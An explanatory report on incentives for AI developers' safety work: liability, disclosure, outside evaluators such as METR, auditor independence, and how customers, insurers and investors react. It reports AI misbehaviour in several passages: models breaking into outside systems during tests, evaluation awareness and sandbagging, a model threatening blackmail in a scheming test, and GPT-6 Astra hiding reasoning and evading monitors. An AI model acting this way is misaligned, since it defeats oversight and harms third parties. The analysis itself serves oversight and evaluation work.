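American courts give developers another reason to exceed a minimum standard. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that these courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is customary. In a 1932 case, a court found it negligent to operate a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. Similarly, an AI developer that met the industry's standard could still be liable if it had skipped a cheap and obvious precaution. But the tugboat case was about a common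 habit, and a court might be more lenient towards a company that had followed a detailed written standard. Lawsuits also come only after someone has been harmed.

### When results help rivals

Some disclosures could speed up a race. If a company reported that much more of its computing was going to internal AI research, the public and its competitors would learn that it was automating that research. Charnock and colleagues recognise that competitors might speed up in response. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this concern, finding that teams can take more risks when they know each other's strength. Charnock and colleagues consider the danger minimal because disclosure also improves oversight. That is not a full answer, since oversight of one company does not change what its rivals have learned. Their practical suggestions are more convincing: companies can publish only approximate or normalised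 figures, delay releasing sensitive details, and give exact numbers to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality.

Information about safeguards can have the opposite effect. Davies and Bearman argue that a developer may hesitate to accept the drawbacks of keeping its models' reasoning easy to monitor without some assurance that its competitors are doing the same. Shared disclosure can provide that assurance. This is a reason for a company to promptly publish which safeguards it uses and how well they work, without details that would help an attacker, and to be more cautious about publishing what its models can do.

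Safety information cannot always be separated from capability information, because readers need to know how dangerous a model is to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. A standard could therefore set different disclosure rules for capability results depending on how much they help a competitor. Rivals would learn little about building a better product from a virology test score, so developers could usually publish it in full. They would learn much more about who is ahead from a score on automating AI research, so a company might publish only whether the model has crossed a fixed threshold and give the exact score to an outside evaluator. The public would then miss any progress below the threshold, so the evaluator would need permission to warn people if a model was approaching the threshold quickly.

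## How outside evaluators check what developers say

Even under a strict disclosure standard, Larkfield could write that its specialists tested Heron for four weeks when they had stopped after nine days. An outsider could expose this only if they could see the test logs, understand them and publish the finding. Nonprofits such as METR do some of this checking at frontier developers, but the developers choose whom to let in and what to show them.

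### From a claim to a published verdict

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development as "very low". METR (2026) published a review of that claim in May.

Anthropic then gave METR access to non-public materials in addition to the report, and METR also used some it had seen during an earlier review. METR examined the evidence, including a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. It found that the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

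METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore have missed its finding that the report didn't justify the conclusion.

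The last step is publication. METR published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections. It recommended the first review. Publishing a review of the original report matters because a developer could otherwise fix whatever problems the evaluator found and publish only the favourable verdict on the corrected version.

An evaluation can also reveal problems before the evaluator has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company missed a set of transcripts in the search that found its models' three break-ins. Staff came across those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in. Anthropic might have found it eventually, but preparing for an outside review led the company to find it then. Anthropic went on to scan about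 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious.

### Four levels of assurance

A report can be called an audit whether the evaluator spent a week with a public app or three months with internal records. To help readers tell such audits apart, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of the table applies the levels to Larkfield.

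| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 | What it could probably establish at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mostly about particular systems | The best current practice | The filters on the public app work, but the unfiltered customer channel could go unnoticed |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less of the company's word, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Testing lasted nine days, unless Larkfield falsified its records |
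| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible | Testing lasted nine days, even if some of the records were wrong |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Larkfield is hiding nothing important |

Even the highest level of audit cannot establish that a model is safe. It can rule out that the company deceived the auditor, but both might have overlooked the same flaw.

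Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an auditor who tests one product thoroughly can still draw the wrong conclusion about its developer. The laboratory that checked only Heron's public app might have made this mistake. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. Any earlier findings about Heron would therefore have lapsed when Larkfield trained it further.

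### What METR learned from the unredacted report

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives three main reasons for thinking that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. First, the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Second, severe hidden misalignment (aims that conflict with what people want) is very unlikely. Third, if a model were misaligned, safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe, though Anthropic calls this only "somewhat likely" for a model with hidden misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere.

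Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

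A hypothetical calculation shows why the reason for judging a risk low matters as much as the judgement itself. One reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 5% chance that it is misaligned and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these chances are independent, the risk is 0.02%. A more sceptical reader agrees on the 1% but puts the other two chances at 30% and 70%, for a risk of 0.21%. Both readers might call their estimates low. If a later model has a 90% chance of being capable enough, with the other chances unchanged, the first reader's estimate rises to 1.8% and the second's to 19%. METR's agreement with Anthropic about the July models is therefore little reassurance about much stronger ones.

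The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since an example of a monitor failing can help someone evade it. But this reason makes examples of failure more likely to be cut than examples of success, so the public version looks too favourable even if every sentence in it is true. Readers who know this can distrust redacted reports in general, but they cannot tell how far to correct for the omissions. Someone who has read both versions can at least tell them in which direction to correct.

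This was still a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on the internal report alone, so if that report had omitted a monitoring failure, the review would probably have missed it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. It made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

METR got far more access for another project, which measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR worked with internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk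 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public saw much less of the evidence this time. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish those conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

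That argument is plausible, but readers now have to trust METR rather than Anthropic about the redacted evidence. Whether this is an improvement depends on the evaluator's incentives.

### Evaluators who depend on the firms they judge

An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an evaluator works for five developers, earns a profit of 1 on each check and expects to do 20 more checks for each developer. If a critical report loses it that developer's business half of the time, the report costs it 10 on average. If an overly lenient report is exposed, all five developers leave and the evaluator loses 100. At a 5% chance of exposure, leniency costs 5 on average, so the evaluator does better by being lenient.

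If other people repeated some of the checks and raised the chance of exposure to 20%, leniency would cost the evaluator 20 on average, and honesty would be more profitable. Alternatively, a third party could assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a common fund. An evaluator would then lose no business by writing a critical report, so even a 5% chance of exposure would make honesty worthwhile.

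The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested these remedies together in the Indian state of Gujarat, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain polluting factories in the state had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, the researchers moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a different system:

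- Factories got an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates (soot and dust), but 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Although 41% of factories complied, 93% got a favourable report, so at most 44% of the factories with favourable reports complied. In the earlier example, where buyers would pay 12 more for a developer they knew to be careful, a certificate this weak would raise the price by less than 0.4, while the check cost 2.

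Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully for factories in the new one than for factories that still hired them directly, so the difference came from the rules rather than from better auditors. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

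The experiment is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect both the auditor's reports and the firms' conduct. It cannot show how much each remedy contributed, because the factories got all of them together. The same rules may achieve less in AI. An engineer can repeat a soot measurement and compare it with a legal limit, and the regulator in Gujarat could punish a factory that exceeded the limit. AI evaluators often have no such limit, and random assignment makes sense only if several organisations are competent to do the work.

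Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards against the same problem. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would prevent a company from shopping for a friendly auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This oversight would be similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. They are less definite about payment, and call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

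Anthropic also requires its evaluators to be independent. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they must have no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. They must also have expertise, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Under these conditions, Anthropic does not pay the evaluators, but it still selects them.

### Evaluators inside the company

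On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would also expand outside evaluators' access, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. The White House accord that autumn encouraged similar steps across the industry.

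An evaluator with an employee's access could check actions that outsiders can't see, such as Anthropic's six-week delay. The evaluator might have seen the training schedule before it changed, and could notice if the training began early under another name.

The access began in October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

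| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

METR does not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Not knowing the architecture could matter a great deal, because some architectures make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for its rivals. According to Clubic, the company still tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. Even METR's other staff who work with Anthropic cannot see what the embedded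 team is doing.

Editorial control was the most disputed part of these arrangements. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic's terms meet part of this proposal. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and it can demand redactions only in categories that Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes as narrow and defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

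How much this protects METR depends on how Anthropic applies the categories. The heavy redactions in November show how much a single category, information that could speed up rivals, can cover. They are not a test of the new terms, because McCandlish said the project was separate from the embedded team and had begun well before it.

Money creates less of a conflict of interest at METR than it did in Gujarat. METR is funded by donations and states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments. At the end of 2025, METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in the following year, a tiny budget by the industry's standards. But companies give METR free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR has assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek's without the companies' involvement,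 because anyone can download them, but it needs a developer's goodwill to see test logs. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its process and how hard it contested redactions.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and has staff who are too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

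METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports is evidence that METR does not simply approve what it sees. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. It weakens the comparison with banking that Amodei and Anthropic both use, because a bank cannot dismiss the examiners that a regulator places in its offices. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Six people also cannot read 481 million transcripts, so they will depend on automated searches and on employees who know where the problems are.

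### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees will be less willing to help evaluators if they think they could lose their jobs for it. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine internal records of the incident, and Korbak was their technical contact.

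The researchers and the company disagree about the reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor their models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing its intellectual property. OpenAI dismissed Wang over access to an executive's email. Wang said the access dated from earlier work and that attempts to have the IT department remove it had failed.

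OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It accused the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A spokesperson said an internal investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI later told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that it agreed with the recommendations in their open letter and remained committed to working with outside researchers, as the letter urged. METR declined to comment.

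Outsiders cannot tell which side is right from what the two have published. The accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still give the evaluator a document the company meant to withhold. Whichever side is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees. An employee who does not know what went wrong will probably avoid anything similar, including conversations the company would have allowed.

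Clear rules would reduce that fear. Anthropic tells its staff that, apart from listed exceptions, they may share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Employees can check the exceptions before speaking. If OpenAI had a similar list and the researchers ignored it, OpenAI could have supported its account by publishing the list and the type of violation, without revealing the information itself.

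### What evaluators do not know how to measure

An evaluator with full access could establish how long Larkfield tested Heron, but would find it harder to determine whether Heron is safe, because the available tests have serious weaknesses.

A model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour, and that the company thinks this may be more common than researchers believe. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. In March, METR (2026) raised the related concern that awareness of tests weakened Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Test recognition affects outside evaluators as much as developers. If both run the same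 kind of test and the model recognises it each time, their agreement is not independent evidence.

Tests also become too easy. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR could still have told a much stronger model apart from Mythos, but it could not measure either precisely. Developers have since released stronger models, and evaluators have to keep producing longer tasks just to maintain the precision they had.

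Some tests may instead exaggerate the danger. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The institute said many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to overstated conclusions. In one famous case, Anthropic's researchers got a model to threaten blackmail by closing off its other options one at a time. The researchers who design such tests reply that they want to know what a model can do in the worst circumstances. That is a reasonable aim, but a customer cannot learn from the result how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

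Even the choice of what to count can make an unsafe model look safe. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises advice on safety tests that Anthropic published in November 2026. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a user who needed to be directed to help. A model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply by the fifth message, which a test of single questions would miss. Anthropic recommends that developers check automated graders against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document their settings so that others can repeat the test.

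Making tests safer can make them less realistic. After its models broke into outside systems during evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped many of the tests that gave models internet access. This protects other companies, but the models customers use often have internet access, so a model without it may have one more clue that it is being tested.

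## How customers, investors, insurers and staff respond to safety information

If an evaluator saw Larkfield's test logs and published that its specialists had stopped after nine days, Larkfield would lose nothing unless customers then paid less, an insurer charged more, investors sold or engineers went elsewhere. The earlier example assumed that customers would pay 12 more for a developer they knew to be careful, but real customers might pay a much smaller premium.

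### Whether users choose better when they know more

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use information about AI systems. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

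Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others got partial disclosure, an accuracy score that was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. A last group, facing nine lemons, got full disclosure. They also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good one with certainty. The pool changed every round, so participants couldn't find a good system and stay with it.

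Even a flawed score can make delegation worthwhile when picking a system at random would not be. With six lemons, a randomly chosen system is right 45% of the time, which is worse than answering alone. If a participant ignores the four systems with low scores, the remaining four good systems and two lemons are right 65% of the time on average. With nine lemons, only one of the four high-scoring systems is good, so their average is 34% and participants do better answering alone.

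| Lemons among the ten | Disclosure | Extra coins per ten decisions, compared with no disclosure | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Partial | 36.4 | 1.2 |
| Six | Partial | 23.8 | 0.8 |
| Nine | Partial | 8.0 (could be chance) | 0.3 |
| Nine | Full | 91.4 | 3.0 |

With partial disclosure, participants delegated about as often as before but picked better systems. When there were fewer than nine lemons, this gain was large enough to offset a doubling in their number. Participants who saw no scores learned little from 30 rounds of feedback. They overestimated how common lemons were when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

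With full disclosure, participants could find a system that was right 90% of the time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, compared with about a third in the other two groups with nine lemons. On average, they earned 147 coins less than if they had delegated everything, a loss of almost a fifth. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons for not delegating more. A careful developer can therefore expect verified information to win customers from careless rivals, but not everyone who would benefit.

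In the experiment, prices were fixed and sellers could not improve, but restaurants could improve when Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for display in their windows in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that diners became more sensitive to hygiene, inspection scores rose, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. The evidence for the first two findings is stronger than for the third, which is doubtful. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues found that the drop in illness did not hold up with better data, partly because a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began.

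Diners can see a restaurant's hygiene grade, a single letter awarded by a public inspector, and can choose to eat next door instead. Few buyers of AI have such simple information. Diners are also the people a dirty kitchen makes ill, whereas a careless AI developer may harm people who were never its customers.

### Safety that protects other people

Suppose a developer can do two kinds of safety work. For 2 per sale, it can stop hidden instructions in a document from hijacking its model, which saves the customer an expected loss of 6. For another 3, it can filter requests about biological weapons and guard its model weights, which saves other people an expected loss of 30 and the customer nothing. As before, customers value the model itself at 100, and the model costs 80 to supply. Customers know exactly what each developer does, and verification is free.

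| Safety work | Price | Developer earns | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Protects customers only | 106 | 24 | 6 |
| Protects other people only | 100 | 17 | 30 |
| Both | 106 | 21 | 36 |

The developer earns most by protecting its customers and nobody else, even though the safety work as a whole seems to pay for itself, since customers pay p = 6 more and it costs k = 5. The part that protects strangers costs k = 3 and adds nothing to what customers will pay (p = 0), and no improvement in disclosure will change that. It would cover its cost only if customers cared about a stranger's loss at least a tenth as much as their own, or if the developer had to pay for at least a tenth of the harm.

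Some safety work protects both customers and outsiders. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told customers that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence". It reported that in a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, the previous model without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. A customer wants a model that stays within its instructions, and so does the company whose systems the model might otherwise break into. By contrast, customers may notice filters against biological weapons only when the filters block a harmless question.

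Tomei and colleagues favour market incentives but do not claim that these alone can protect society. Their formula for valuing an AI investment starts from the investor's private return, which omits harm to others unless someone adds it.

### What businesses and governments buy

Spending data offer a rough test of whether businesses punish safety failures. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and handles invoices, reports what share of its mostly American business customers pay each AI developer. The table combines figures from four Ramp publications: *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), *Cracks in the AI thesis*, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The August figures are calculated from the changes reported for September.

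| 2026 | Pay OpenAI | Pay Anthropic | Safety news that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% | |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | Both companies disclose that their models broke into outside systems |
| August | 39.5% | 43.6% | Anthropic discloses that its filters were off for contractors |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% | OpenAI releases Astra and reports that it is harder to monitor |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers |

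OpenAI's share hardly changed after the break-in, and it had already been flat in June. Anthropic's growth slowed in August and September. This may have been because of its disclosure about the filters, but customers also had complaints about its models. xAI, which Ramp now lists as SpaceXAI, grew fastest in October. Its share rose by 2.2 points to 6.3%, three months after the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it an F for safety.

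These figures could miss some customers' reactions. They count the businesses that pay a developer, not how much each one pays, so a bank that kept its subscription but stopped giving the model sensitive work would still be counted. Astra was also a better product than its predecessor, so it may have attracted more customers than the safety news put off. Still, a large commercial penalty for unsafe behaviour would probably have shown up somewhere.

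Customers could have left, since Ramp reports that switching between models is increasingly easy for companies and that contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are not very restrictive. Customers do respond to price. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it was the most capable model on the market but cost about twice as much as OpenAI's best. It made up only 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models in its first month, according to Ramp. Customers who hesitate to pay for better performance may not pay much for better safety either.

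Amodei argues that safety sells because businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic's lead among businesses is consistent with this view, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the lead largely to the company's early focus on business customers. Businesses that value control may also mean that they want a model that follows instructions, and such a model is not necessarily hard to misuse.

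Governments differ from most customers because the other people an unsafe AI system could harm are often their own citizens. Tomei and colleagues point out that the US military, with a budget of $916 billion, can shape whole industries through its purchasing rules. It already sets three levels of cybersecurity requirements for contractors and requires verification. A similar rule for AI could give developers a financial reason to protect the public.

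A government may also want something that a developer considers unsafe. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that the US Department of War objected to Anthropic's refusal to support lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to a Politico report relayed in Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos on the day OpenAI released Astra. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to worse treatment in government purchasing. The dispute concerned permitted uses rather than testing or disclosure, so it is poor evidence of how the Pentagon would treat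 a developer with an unusually good system card.

### Insurers

An insurer that covers a developer's liability pays when the developer's model harms people who are not its customers, so it has a financial reason to care about their safety. It can also ask for confidential evidence before it sets a price. Tomei and colleagues explain that insurers can charge careful firms less, refuse careless ones or exclude certain risks. For example, when premiums for commercial property rose in the United States, some owners replaced their roofs to get better rates. Cyber insurers reduce premiums for firms with good security and turn away some with bad security.

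Insurance premiums reward safety work less when the risk is a catastrophe. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, warns that even the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of damage and the developer can buy only $2 billion of cover. Safety work that reduces the annual chance of the accident from 0.1% to 0.05% prevents $50 million of expected damage a year. But it saves the insurer only $1 million a year, so the annual premium can fall by little more than $1 million.

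Insurers also spread risk by covering many firms that are unlikely to have accidents at the same time. If thousands of firms build on the same AI model, one flaw could affect them all at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest that insurers could pass some of this risk to capital markets through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster occurs. They concede that a strong market for AI insurance still needs legal, regulatory and scientific advances, and their examples of insurance changing behaviour come from other industries.

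### Investors

Prospectuses give investors long lists of warnings. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, compared with 38 out of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, which owns xAI. A longer list does not mean that a company is more dangerous, and much of Anthropic's list concerns ordinary business risks.

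The warnings do not seem to have frightened investors. An earlier funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for the listing. These valuations do not show that investors ignored the warnings, because fast-growing revenue could easily outweigh worries about safety. Investors did visibly react to sales. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by about 4% when its revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter. Thezvi blamed the slowdown mainly on unpopular models and on Astra's strength.

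thezvi also found that Anthropic played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. A company that expected investors to reward such costs would have reason to emphasise them. The founders did call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization" in their letter to shareholders, so they did not hide the subject, and a month later the company announced its six-week delay.

Tomei and colleagues use BP as an example of investors forcing a company to change. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP lost $105 billion, or 55%, of its market value and paid $65 billion for the clean-up and legal settlements. Investors then demanded that it disclose its risks more fully. But they did so only after the spill, and they had money at stake because the law made BP pay for damage to other people. Investors can strengthen the effect of liability, but the case gives little reason to think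 they would press a company to protect other people without it.

Investors who own shares in several developers have a further reason to object to carelessness. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and new rules that hurt the whole industry. Suppose a careless developer saves $1 billion by taking a 1% risk of an accident that would cost it $50 billion and its rivals $150 billion. An investor who owned only that developer would expect to gain $0.5 billion, but one who owned the whole industry would expect to lose $1 billion and could vote against the managers who took the risk. Such a vote would achieve little at Anthropic, because one share entrusted to the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, as thezvi explains.

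### Recruiting and the race to the top

Engineers and researchers may care more than customers do about harm to strangers, and developers compete hard to hire them. In September 2026, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and annual revenue of $6.6 million per employee. This average doesn't measure what the company would lose if one person left, but it suggests why a developer would change a policy to attract a few good researchers.

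Amodei bases much of the case for a "race to the top" on recruiting. He argues that when a leading company adopts a responsible practice, it attracts talented people and pushes rivals to do the same. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a practice like this. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He writes that after a few do so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can learn from its risk reports.

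Amodei's argument that competition for staff spreads safety practices is plausible because developers value skilled staff, who can turn down job offers from a careless developer. OpenAI also promised evaluators more access on the same day as Anthropic, although political pressure may have played a part. However, Amodei doesn't say how many practices have spread this way, and a rival that becomes "interested" in a practice may not adopt it.

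The blogger thezvi likes that competition for staff can push AI developers to do more safety work, but suspects that the reasons candidates give exaggerate how much they care about safety. Someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite a safety practice as their reason for joining because the company expects it, when the real reason was pay or prestige. A rival would then overestimate how much the practice helps recruiting. This could still lead the rival to do more safety work, but only until it noticed that the practice brought in no extra staff.

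A deeper objection is that the race to the top also speeds up AI. Amodei admits that a company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it is in the lead, and that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the trade-off. thezvi considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate". If so, developers are accelerating AI in exchange for safety measures that will not be enough.

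Imitation can also be slow and incomplete. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published the first one, and some developers still have none. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, improvements by the others do not help much. People who worry about safety may also avoid working for that developer, which leaves it with staff who are less likely to object.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

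When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it openly reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, had more control over its written reasoning, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test without getting caught, it could.

OpenAI argued that Astra was nevertheless safer overall. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which staff instructed the model to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all customer use in which the model operates tools. Accepting a model that is harder to monitor may well be reasonable if it misbehaves less, but the evidence that Astra misbehaves less is weaker if it recognises tests and can hide its reasoning.

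The disclosure drew considerable scrutiny. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* raised the idea that ordinary consumers could refuse the model. Within a week, US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman to ask why OpenAI had released a model that was better at evading accountability so soon after its agents had hacked other firms (Blumenthal, 2026).

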